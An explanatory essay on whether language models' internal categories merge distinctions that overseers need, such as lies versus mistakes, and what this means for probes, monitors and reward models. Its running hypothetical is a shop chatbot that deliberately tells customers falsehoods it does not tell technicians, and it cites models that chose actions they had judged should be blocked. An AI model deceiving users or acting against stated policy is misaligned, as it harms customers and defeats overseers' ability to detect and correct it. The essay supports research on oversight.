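# When a Model's Internal Categories Are Coarser Than the Human Concepts Its Overseers Use

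## What it means for a model's categories to be coarser than ours

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, and a chatbot is a language model trained further to act as an assistant. During training, the model comes to treat some situations alike and others differently, and nobody writes those groupings down. The people who oversee it use their own categories, such as lying, guessing, persuading and manipulating. A model's category is coarser than a human one when it groups together cases that the human concept separates.

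Suppose a customer asks a phone shop's chatbot whether a certain phone is waterproof, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. The customer sees the same answer whatever caused the error. The manufacturer may have changed the design after the chatbot's training data ended, so the model gave the answer its data supported. The data may have contained nothing about this phone, so the model produced a likely-sounding reply. Or the model may have the right specification and give it whenever a technician asks, but say yes to customers because an earlier round of training rewarded sales.

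The overseer who finds the error also has to find its cause, because each cause needs a different repair. If the chatbot's data was out of date, it needs newer data. If it tends to guess, it needs training that rewards it for admitting ignorance. If it had the right answer and gave a wrong one anyway, neither repair will fix the problem, and the overseer has reason to distrust whatever else it told customers that month.

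Overseers cannot tell what happened from the reply alone, so they look for other evidence, much of it inside the model. As a model processes a text, it computes many numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations, such as whether the model takes a sentence to be true. A monitor is any system that flags outputs for review, whether it reads the output itself, the reasoning that the model writes before answering, or the activations. A probe can serve as a monitor. Reward models are used earlier, during training. Developers train a reward model on human judgements to score outputs, then use the scores to train the chatbot. A probe can find only properties that are present in the activations, and a reward model can reward only differences that it detects.

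### Lies, mistakes and guesses

A lie is an assertion of something that the speaker believes to be false. Philosophers usually require more. The traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Leaving out the intention makes the definition depend on belief, which suits chatbots because their intentions are even harder to establish than their beliefs. An actor on stage, or a model playing a villain at a user's request, says false things without asserting them, so they aren't lying.

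On the traditional definition, a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Sartre, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade is there, so by this definition Ibbieta lied while saying something true. The encyclopedia gives the opposite example of George, who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He is wrong, but he believes it, so he is not lying. A device that perfectly sorted true statements from false ones would put Ibbieta with the honest speakers and George with the liars.

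George made an honest mistake, which is a false assertion that the speaker believes. A guess falls between an honest mistake and a lie, because the speaker has little confidence in the answer but does not believe it is false. The encyclopedia quotes one popular wording, from Isenberg, on which a liar need only "not believe" the statement, so a guess passed off as fact could count as a lie. On the stricter wording, the speaker must believe the statement is false, so a guess is not a lie. The stricter wording is more useful for the phone shop, because a chatbot that bluffs needs different treatment from one that hides what it knows.

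*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a pragmatic definition of belief, under which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as though it did. By that standard, the chatbot that warns technicians about water damage believes that the phone is not waterproof, whatever it tells customers. The paper focuses on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. This differs from being incorrect, hallucinating (inventing details), and stating known falsehoods with no intent to deceive. A model that gets a recent event wrong because its training data stopped too early counts as mistaken rather than deceptive.

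Their experiments also make the distinction look less firm than the definitions suggest. They gave Google's Gemini standing instructions saying it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then struggled to get it to drop the claim. They concluded that the instructions had changed the model's belief about its identity, so "I am Qwen" was better described as sincere. By the same reasoning, if the phone shop's instructions say the phone is waterproof, the chatbot's false answer would be an honest mistake, and whoever wrote the instructions would be responsible for any lie.

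Children also have to learn the difference between a lie and a mistake. *Right and righteous* describes a study in which 128 children aged three to five understood well which of the words "truth", "lie", "mistake", "right" and "wrong" go with true statements and which with false ones, but showed little awareness that "lie" and "mistake" assume different things about what the speaker knew. Their grasp grows with age. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* cites work by Rizzo and colleagues in which American children aged three to thirteen judged unintentional false claims less blameworthy than deliberate lies, and the older ones attended more to the speaker's benign intentions than to the falsehood. Like the younger children, a chatbot could use "lie" and "mistake" fluently, and often correctly, while having little more than a single category for false statements.

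### Persuasion and manipulation

The other recurring distinction is between persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion is influence on someone's beliefs or choices, and it is fair when it works through reasons the person can assess. Manipulation works by subverting or bypassing the person's reasoning. Philosophers dispute where manipulation begins, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most accounts by whether they stress bypassed reason, trickery or pressure. Its everyday examples are easier to agree on. In one, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. After failing to give her good reasons, he exaggerates the advantages of his own plan, makes her feel guilty, or makes her doubt her judgement so that she will rely on his.

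The phone shop's chatbot could steer a customer towards the more expensive phone by comparing battery life and repair costs, which she can check, or by hinting that people who are not technical tend to regret choosing for themselves.

Overseers have good reason to treat persuasion and manipulation differently. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, and the same reasoning applies to a sale. A customer whom the chatbot talked out of trusting herself has not made a choice in the way that a customer who weighed the battery figures has. Suppressing all influence is not a safe alternative, because a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind could not talk a customer out of a bad purchase.

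As with lying, the difference may not be clear from the words alone. A surgeon can tell patients that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent fatality rate. The information is the same, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. People disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating patients, and checking the statement for accuracy would not settle the question.

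### Two ways of dividing the same cases

An overseer could collect every false statement the chatbot made in a month, set aside the guesses, and sort the rest into lies and mistakes. This is the target distinction, the one a monitor or reward should follow. The model divides the same statements in its own way. Two statements belong to the same internal category if the model represents or treats them as the same. Mathematicians call such a division a partition, which means that every statement belongs to exactly one group.

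Suppose also that some of the false statements are about phones and the rest are about contracts. The model's partition can then relate to the overseer's in four ways.

| The model's partition | How it groups the false statements | Do its groups separate lies from mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Lies; mistakes | Yes |
| Finer | Lies about phones; lies about contracts; mistakes about phones; mistakes about contracts | Yes, once someone merges the groups |
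| Coarser | All false statements together | No |
| Cuts across | Statements about phones; statements about contracts | No |

A little notation explains the last column. Suppose *h*(*x*) is the human category of a case *x*, and *m*(*x*) is the model's. A monitor that receives only the model's category has to compute its verdict as some function *f*(*m*(*x*)). Some *f* matches the human category in every case if and only if no two cases share a model category but differ in their human one. If some lie *x* and some mistake *y* have *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*), every possible *f* gives them the same verdict. Neither a more sophisticated classifier nor more labelled examples can change this while *m* stays the same.

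An internal category is coarse if it contains cases from both sides of the target distinction. By that definition, the bottom two rows both contain coarse categories. A model whose partition cuts across the human one draws a different distinction from the one the overseer needs.

This picture is simplified. Models represent many things by degree, and a model might separate lies from mistakes when the subject is phones but merge them when it is contracts. If a model's own belief about a phone differs between when it lies and when it is mistaken, something in its activations or behaviour must differ too. But it may still lack a single category that covers its lies about phones, contracts and everything else. Smith and colleagues make the related point that probes can generalise beyond their training examples only if some consistent mechanism operates when the model lies. Lacking a distinction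 is therefore a different fault from having one that is hard to read or that the model doesn't use.

Studies of ordinary concepts suggest that the cases in the lower rows of the table actually occur. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) compared the groups that earlier language models form with linguists' labels. Merging fine grammatical labels into broad ones, such as the various kinds of verb into "verb", doubled the match rate for most models, to between 39 and 53 percent. Broad labels are easier for any grouping to match, but a doubling still means that many of the models' groups mixed several fine classes while staying inside a broad one.

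*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) similarly reports that large language models form broad categories much as people do, but agree only modestly with finer human judgements, such as how typical an item is of its category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. This is weaker evidence that models' categories are coarser than ours, because typicality is a matter of degree within one category rather than a boundary between two.

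*The Grounding Gap* (2026) illustrates the bottom row more closely. It examined the properties that 21 language models attach to abstract concepts. The models produced more verbal associations than people do, and fewer properties related to internal states and emotions. The best model's pattern correlated with the human one at about 0.38, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 0.97 for agreement among people. Because a speaker's belief is an internal state, the shortfall in those properties may be a sign that models blur lies and mistakes, but it doesn't show that they can't tell them apart.

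### The older worry about mismatched world models

Alignment researchers have worried for years about machines that categorize the world differently than people do. Paul Christiano put the worry in its best-known form when he asked how a machine can answer honestly if its model of the world differs from that of the person asking. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. The predictor must somehow register the tampering to predict what the camera will show.

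The researchers want to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can label only the cases they understand, and two different reporters fit those labels equally well. The *direct translator* takes its answer from the predictor's own variables. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so it reports a safe diamond whenever the tampering would fool that person. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and the human's.

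A direct translator is possible only if each human concept is a function of the predictor's variables. In one of the report's examples, the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, while the human thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which human description covers that point. The predictor's partition is finer than the human one, so the function *f* exists, however complicated.

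Most of the mismatches in the report allow for this kind of translation. An AI might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, or it might forecast events using alien principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. The second AI comes closest to having coarse categories, but Christiano and colleagues still expect a translation to exist, because such an AI should be good at predicting what individuals say. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, where the AI's workings are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts and may have no short explanation.

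A plainer retelling on the forum LessWrong, *introduction to inaccessible information*, describes what translation can lose. An AI that has traced Alice's cough to exotic nanobots may report only that she is sick, because the human picture of the world doesn't include nanobots. A coarse category causes the opposite loss, since the machine has only one concept where the person has two. A commenter under the post suggested in passing that a future AI might draw coarser or finer boundaries than people do.

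Christiano and colleagues chose questions about plain facts in the outside world rather than questions about whether the AI is "lying". They ask for a reporter that never gives an answer the model clearly "knows" to be worse than another. If a distinction is wholly absent from the model, there is no such knowledge to elicit, so a reporter that guesses meets their standard. There is also no direct translator to find, because no function of the model's variables yields the human concept. Training a reporter on human labels might build the missing distinction from scratch or teach the reporter to imitate the labellers, and agreement with the labels would not show which had happened.

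## Absent, hard to read or unused: three ways a distinction can be missing

Someone who says that a chatbot has one category for lies and mistakes could mean three things. The activations might contain nothing that separates the two. They might contain the difference in a form that the overseer's probe can't extract. Or a probe might detect the difference easily while the chatbot behaves the same way in both cases. A monitor would fail in the first two situations but could work well in the third.

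### When the information is absent

Suppose that the phone shop's overseer has set the chatbot's guesses aside, and that 20 of every 100 remaining false statements are lies. Let *Y* be the target distinction (lie or mistake), *Z* the activations, and *C* the coarse category, "false statement". Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. *H*(*Y*|*C*) is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once someone knows *C*, about 0.72 bits for a 20–80 split. The conditional information is the part of that uncertainty that the activations remove:

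*I*(*Y*;*Z*|*C*) = *H*(*Y*|*C*) − *H*(*Y*|*Z*,*C*)

The distinction is absent when this quantity is zero. What follows for a monitor takes three steps to derive.

1. Anyone who has the activations can work out the category from them, so learning *C* as well adds nothing: *P*(*Y*|*Z*,*C*) = *P*(*Y*|*Z*).
2. The conditional information equals the average, over all cases, of a measure of the gap between *P*(*Y*|*Z*) and *P*(*Y*|*C*). The gap is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.
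3. An average of numbers that are never negative can be zero only if all of them are. So *P*(*Y*|*Z*) = *P*(*Y*|*C*) for every pattern of activations that actually occurs.

Every false statement therefore has a 20 percent chance of being a lie, whatever its activations look like. No classifier, however large, can beat that base rate. A classifier that flags half the lies will on average flag half the mistakes too.

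*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves a related identity, in which the conditional information equals the information the full representation carries about *Y* minus the information the coarser summary carries. The subtraction matters because a coarse category can be quite informative. True statements are rarely lies, so a probe that detects only falsehood will look like a decent lie detector on a mixture of true and false statements. Similarly, when Pimentel and colleagues measured how much information BERT, an early language model, adds about a word's part of speech beyond what the word alone provides, they found a gain in only five of eleven languages.

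*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) presents the same equation as a desirable property, where *Y* is a model's prediction and *C* is a short list of concepts. If the conditional information is zero, the concepts account for the prediction and a user can ignore everything else. But if *Y* is a distinction that the overseer needs and hoped to find outside *C*, zero conditional information means that nothing outside *C* adds information about it.

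Taken literally, though, the condition rarely holds for a chatbot's own statements. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard language model almost surely gives different activations to any two different prompts. Two prompts can share the same activations only at parameter values that random initialization has zero probability of producing and that ordinary training doesn't reach. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activations. They concluded that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason.

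A chatbot's activations depend only on its fixed parameters and the text it has processed. If those two things determine whether a reply is a lie, then someone with unlimited skill at reading activations could tell from them whether it is. A distinction is strictly absent only when it depends on something outside the text. Suppose a customer making a warranty claim writes that her phone has never been in water. She may be lying, or she may not know that her son dropped it in the bath. If the conversation is the same either way, the activations are too, and no probe can tell the two cases apart.

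### When the information is there but hard to read

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt exactly from the activations at every position in one layer. An overseer could use it to recover a whole conversation and hand the text to an expert on lying. This would prove the information was in the activations, but the expert would do nearly all the work of finding the lie.

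Ordinary information theory doesn't measure how easy information is to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that assigning every sentence a unique serial number preserves all the information in the sentence. By this measure, a list of serial numbers is as informative about grammar as BERT, although nobody could learn grammar from the list.

*Usable information* corrects for this by fixing in advance what the reader is able to do. The idea comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, whose main example is an intercepted message in code. The message contains the enemy's plans in full, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Let *V* be the set of classifiers that the reader may use. The uncertainty that remains, *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*Z*), is the average error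 of the best classifier in *V*, where the error on a case is −log of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. Usable information is the reduction in this error that comes from seeing *Z*:

*I*<sub>V</sub>(*Z*→*Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*Z*)

If *V* contains every possible classifier, usable information equals the ordinary measure. With a smaller *V*, usable information can be zero even when the ordinary information is complete.

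Lying could easily produce such a case. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 if the chatbot believes that a phone has some feature and −1 if it believes the opposite. A second number is +1 if its answer is yes and −1 if its answer is no. Among false answers, the numbers differ for lies and match for mistakes. The simplest common probe is linear, which means that it takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. For any weights, the sums for the two kinds of lie, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), average to zero, and so do the sums for the two kinds of mistake, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). No threshold can therefore put both kinds of lie on one side and both kinds of mistake on the other. If all four combinations are equally common, the activations contain one bit of information about whether a false answer is a lie, and a linear probe that outputs probabilities can use none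 of it.

The product of the two numbers separates lies from mistakes, because it is −1 for every lie and +1 for every mistake. If a later layer of the model computes that product, a linear probe on that layer will be able to read it. This is what Xu and colleagues mean when they say that computation can create usable information. The later layer contains nothing new about the phone or the answer, but it has done the multiplication, which the linear probe could not do.

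"Hard to read" therefore always means hard for a particular probe to read, and researchers disagree about which probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues argued for the best-performing one, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information in a representation. Hewitt and colleagues replied that estimating total information is not the goal, and they treat the choice of *V* as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. An overseer's choice is more practical, since *V* is whatever probe they can train on their labelled examples and run on every reply within budget.

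Hewitt and colleagues extend this definition to measure what a probe gains from the activations when it already has some baseline information. If the baseline is the coarse category, the measure gives the usable information about lying that the activations add once the probe is given that a statement is false. When this is zero, a monitor built from the permitted probes does no better than it would if the distinction were absent.

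### When the model does not use it

A distinction can also be easy to read from a model's activations but make no difference to what the model does. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it.

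*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a setting closer to oversight. It gave three open-weight models a simulated workspace in which some actions were possible but against the stated policy. The models sometimes judged correctly that an action should be blocked and preferred it anyway. The researchers trained a probe on activations from the judging task and applied it unchanged to activations from the choosing task. Its best AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 across the models. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores show that information about the policy was still present in the activations when the models chose.

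They then steered the models, which means adding a direction to the activations while a model runs. Pushing along the direction that controlled the verdict reliably moved the verdict towards "block", but it moved the choice of action only 1 to 4 percent as much as an equal push along a direction taken from the choice itself. In one of the models, Mistral, swapping the internal state behind the verdict barely affected the action when the written verdict stayed the same, but the action shifted strongly when the written verdict changed. The action seems to have depended on the written verdict and hardly at all on the internal state that produced it.

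Even when a model uses a property, a probe for that property may rely on parts of the model's activations that have little effect on its answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on a Google model instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe relied on and 1 percent for random ones. Nearly all the flips went from "true" to "false" whatever the facts were, so they did not make the model honest.

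The broadest result comes from *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which covers six sizes of the Pythia model at eight stages of training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first stage, but steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. In four of the other five, it pushed the answers the wrong way. Xun tried only the simplest kind of steering, so a more elaborate intervention might have worked, and the models are small by current standards. The result is still a reason not to assume that a direction that is good for reading a variable is also good for steering.

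Some philosophers would deny that an unused distinction is part of the model's representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding, under which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses that information to perform a task. Because the criterion is relative to a task, it suits the workspace experiment. Those models used the policy information when they judged an action but made little use of it when they chose one, so by this criterion the same model had a fine category for judging and a coarse one for choosing.

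### What monitoring and correction need

A monitor that reads activations needs the distinction to be readable, but the model doesn't have to use it. A probe can still distinguish a chatbot's lies from its mistakes if the chatbot doesn't act on the difference. Xun draws the same conclusion about probes as early-warning sensors.

A distinction can be used to correct a model only if changing how the model represents it changes what the model does. If the shop tries to steer its chatbot away from lying by adjusting a direction that only the probe relies on, the probe's score will improve but customers will get the same answers. A reward model's behaviour is its score, so if its activations separate manipulation from persuasion but its score doesn't depend on the difference, it will reward both equally.

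Conversely, a chatbot's behaviour might depend on a distinction that no practical probe can read, as in the example of the two numbers. A monitor on the activations would then fail, but further training on labelled replies might still succeed, because training adjusts the model's own computation without needing a probe to find the distinction first. So a probe's success or failure is poor evidence of whether correction will work. To tell these cases apart, researchers need experiments that change the activations as well as read them.

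### Concepts with no single counterpart

The target distinction might correspond to many unrelated things, rather than to one thing that the activations contain or lack. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it attacks. A program that searches through possible sequences of moves may play discovered attacks often enough for an opponent to plan around them. But nothing inside the program has to represent "discovered attack", because each time the search may have found only that this move led to the best positions.

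They call this a *tacit* representation, a regularity in behaviour with no common mechanical cause. The chess example is only meant to show that a pattern can be real and useful to an observer even if there is no single thing for a probe to find. They don't think language models work quite like a chess search.

The phone shop's chatbot could lie in this way. It might say that phones are waterproof because sales training rewarded that answer, and hide cancellation fees because it picked up the habit from old customer-service transcripts. An overseer would call both of these lies, but a probe trained on the lies about phones might detect all of those and miss every lie about fees. The chatbot would then divide lies more finely than the overseer does. To merge the groups, the overseer would need labelled examples of each, and may not know how many groups there are.

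### When a translation is guaranteed

Overseers would benefit from knowing in advance which human concepts an AI must have some version of. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result of this kind for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. The result shows when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Here Alice would be the overseer and Bob the AI.

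Her latent has to meet two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once someone knows the latent, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either of two distant parts of the container, and once someone knows the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one part gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions *natural*.

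The proof assumes that Bob's latent also mediates, so everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common must pass through it. Alice can work out her latent from either part, so it is among the things they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. The converse also holds. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent can be a function of each only if each part alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition. If each part leaves a little uncertainty about Alice's latent, the result still holds approximately, and Bob's latent leaves at most a little more uncertainty.

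This argument requires Bob's latent to mediate and Alice's to be redundant, so redundancy is the condition to check for a human concept. Whether a phone is waterproof meets this condition fairly well, because either the specification sheet or a year of repair records would usually be enough to determine it. It therefore looks like an AI predicting the same evidence would have to capture truth and falsehood about ordinary products in some form.

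A single lie does much worse on redundancy, which requires each of the chatbot's answers to be enough on its own to expose the lie. The overseer can't tell from the false reply to a customer whether the chatbot was lying, or from the answer to a technician what it told the customer, so both answers are needed. A habit of lying is a better candidate. If the overseer compares the chatbot's answers to customers and technicians throughout March, and again throughout April, either month might be enough to establish the habit, much as either half of a long series of rolls reveals that a die is loaded.

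Even this assumes that the chatbot has steady beliefs. As with Gemini's claim to be Qwen, the technician's wording might have changed what the chatbot believed. Smith and colleagues add that observers usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what it wants, and nobody has a comparably good idea of what language models want.

Manipulation is also a poor fit. Some messages are recognizably manipulative, such as one that tries to make a customer feel guilty for hesitating, but others are not, as the dispute over the surgeon's survival rates showed. The customer's later reaction is no more conclusive, because people regret fair purchases and are sometimes happy with ones they were manipulated into. Whether a message bypassed her reasoning depends on what happened in her head, and neither the message nor the outcome reliably determines that.

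If an AI fails the test, the theorem gives no assurance that it has the concept, though it still might. If it passes, the theorem guarantees that some function maps the AI's latents to the human concept, so the concept isn't absent. But that function could be too complicated for any practical probe, and the AI might never act on the concept. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the AI predicts the relevant evidence differently from the overseer, as a more capable system often would.

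The result also depends on which evidence the model has to predict. A character's lie in a novel tends to leave several traces, such as a motive in one chapter and a confession in another, and a reader could often identify the lie from either. Learning from such books gives a model more reason to separate characters' lies from their mistakes than the phone shop's records would give it to separate lies from mistakes in its own replies.

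## How training produces coarse categories, and whether scale refines them

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does at its task. Distinctions that lower the loss tend to get stronger, while those that don't affect it develop only as by-products of something else. Suppose the phone shop trains a small classifier to predict whether each of its chatbot's answers is right or wrong. Lies and mistakes are both labeled "wrong", so separating them would lower the loss only if lies had some sign of their own that made them easier to recognize as wrong.

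Images are the easiest data for studying whether a classifier picks up such signs anyway, because researchers can merge or split the labels and see what the network learns.

### Why coarse labels can leave fine features unlearned

In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) analysed a small network that sorts images into two classes, such as cats and dogs, each with *k* subclasses, such as breeds. An image consists of many patches. Some show a feature that the whole class shares, such as the shape of a cat's ears. About as many show a feature of one subclass, such as a breed's fur, and the rest are noise. The network learns only from the labels "cat" and "dog", and the paper analyses how its neurons change during training.

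1. Before training, the random starting values give every feature a similar number of neurons that happen to respond to it. The network therefore responds about as strongly to fur as to ears.
2. Each training step strengthens a feature's neurons in proportion to how often the feature appears. Ears appear in every cat image, but one breed's fur appears in only one cat image in *k*. The ear neurons therefore grow about *k* times as fast.
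3. The size of each step also depends on how wrong the network still is. Once the ears are enough to classify the training images, the steps become tiny, and the fur neurons never catch up.

If a network trains on 1,000 cat images, 100 from each of ten breeds, one pass through the data gives the ear neurons 1,000 pushes towards "cat" and the neurons for each breed's fur 100. When the response to ears has reached 5, the response to any one breed's fur is about 0.5. Under the usual loss, the size of each push is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. That probability starts at 50 percent. Once the ear and fur responses add up to a score of 5.5, it is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>5.5</sup>), or about 0.4 percent, so the pushes have shrunk to less than a hundredth of their original size. The network now classifies cats almost perfectly, and its response to each breed's fur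 has stalled at about a tenth of its response to ears.

Hong and colleagues proved that a network trained on coarse labels keeps misclassifying a substantial share of close-up photographs that show no ears, for as long as anyone could practically train it. A network trained on breed labels gets nearly all of them right. Within the images of one breed, that breed's fur is as common as the ears, so the network's responses to both grow at the same rate.

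The proof applies to a two-layer network with many subclasses. It assumes that every training image shows the common feature, which the researchers acknowledge exaggerates the effect. Their experiments with larger networks support the proof's conclusion up to a point. On photographs of living things in 11 broad groups, training first on finer labels reduced later errors up to about 1,000 subclasses, but errors rose again beyond that. Random fine labels did worst. Finer labels seem to help when they follow real differences and each subclass has enough examples.

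### Why fine structure can survive anyway

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) got what looks like the opposite result. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into pairs such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They then trained a network on the five merged labels until it classified every training image correctly.

Earlier work had found that by this stage the last layer's activations for all images with the same label converge towards a single point, which researchers call *neural collapse*. The activations did form five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The researchers used an algorithm to split each cluster into two groups without using the original labels, then trained a simple classifier on those groups. It scored over 93 percent on the ten-class test,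 about as well as the same kind of network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

Both results can be right, mainly because the inputs differ. Airplanes and dogs have no obvious feature in common that cats and ships lack, so a network learning the label "airplane or dog" more or less has to learn what each looks like. Cats of different breeds do share a feature, and a network that learns it doesn't need the features that distinguish the breeds.

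A second experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 natural groups. The activations for bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, though separate from those for buses, pickup trucks and trains. The activations for crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. When the researchers grouped the classes at random instead, the activations for different classes were much further apart.

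The number of subclasses also matters. By the reasoning in the cat example, with two subclasses a fine feature grows half as much as a common one, rather than a tenth as much. The stage of training matters too, because the ten original classes showed up in the activations early on, and the merged labels pulled the pairs together only later. The two papers also measure different things. The theorem concerns how strongly a network responds to a fine feature, and a clustering algorithm can find a response that is too weak to affect the classification. The results depend on the kind of network as well, since two designs kept the fine structure of CIFAR-10 and a third, VGG, did not.

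The chatbot's lies about waterproofing resemble its mistakes, much as bicycles resemble motorcycles. Both are false, and they can share the same subject and wording, so the shop's right-or-wrong classifier would probably fail to distinguish them. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the chatbot itself, because a language model doesn't learn from a handful of coarse labels.

### Which distinctions help to predict text

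A language model predicts each word, or piece of a word, from tens of thousands of possibilities. Its training labels are therefore very fine-grained, and learning a distinction lowers the loss whenever it helps predict what comes next.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a model gains by tracking whether a text is true. Each text in their artificial data states two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability *ρ* both answers are correct, and otherwise both are chosen at random from *N* possible answers. A model that has memorized the facts can check the first answer and use the result to predict the second. When *N* is large, the average loss on the second answer, in bits, is as follows.

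- **Without tracking truth:** the model gives the correct answer a probability of about *ρ* and divides the rest among the others. Its loss is *H*₂(*ρ*) + (1 − *ρ*) log₂ *N*.
- **With tracking:** the model is certain of the answer in truthful texts and can only guess in random ones. Its loss is (1 − *ρ*) log₂ *N*.

The saving is *H*₂(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the fraction of texts that are truthful. It peaks at one bit when half the texts are truthful and falls to 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. Small networks trained on the 99 percent mix still learned to separate true from false. They did so in two phases, memorizing the facts quickly and developing the distinction much more slowly.

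In real text, the saving depends on whether falsehoods cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event happened. About 2 percent of the events with a definite answer had not happened. If one event in an article had not happened, the chance that another had not was about 4 percent. This evidence is indirect, because an article that correctly reports a failed merger contains no falsehood. The researchers also found that false statements early in a text biased the later predictions of ordinary pretrained models, which is consistent with their account.

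In this analysis, "truth" means agreement with the most frequent answer in the training data, regardless of what the speaker believes. A liar and a mistaken person who both say that Rome is the capital of France add the same false statement to the data. Training on this data would therefore produce only a coarse category of false statements, covering both lies and mistakes.

Separating lies from mistakes would have to reduce prediction loss further, and the reduction is likely to be small. In the earlier example, the uncertainty about whether a false statement was a lie was 0.72 bits. Suppose that the text after a false statement reveals whether it was a lie one time in a hundred, equally often for lies and for mistakes. A model that already separated the two correctly would then reduce its loss by about 0.007 bits per false statement on average.

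### How finely language models divide ordinary concepts

Nobody has measured that saving for lies in real text, but there is considerable evidence on how finely language models divide more ordinary concepts. The largest comparison is in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, which took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. The researchers extracted the activations for each item from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They used an algorithm to group the items, then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match.

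Every model beat chance, and their scores at their best layers averaged about 0.55. Size made no consistent difference in English, where BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as models a hundred times larger. But larger models did better in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. The researchers think this is because the smaller models were trained on too little text in those languages.

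The researchers then tested distinctions within categories. They checked whether items that people had rated as more typical of a category had activations closer to those for the category's name. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and the human ratings was below 0.2. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, it was about 0.15 on all three sets of ratings.

Word2Vec, a far simpler method from 2013, scored between 0.35 and 0.44 on the same test. The test probably measures how a model arranges single words in its first layer, which in a large model may be a poor guide to what it can distinguish. Word2Vec's score is therefore weak evidence that it captures more about birds than Llama 3 does.

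The paper also reports that models' groups are more "efficient" than human categories, on a score that combines the complexity of the grouping with the spread of items inside each group. It interprets this as a sign that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. But the sorting algorithm chooses groups that minimize the spread, which gave the models' groups an advantage over the human ones.

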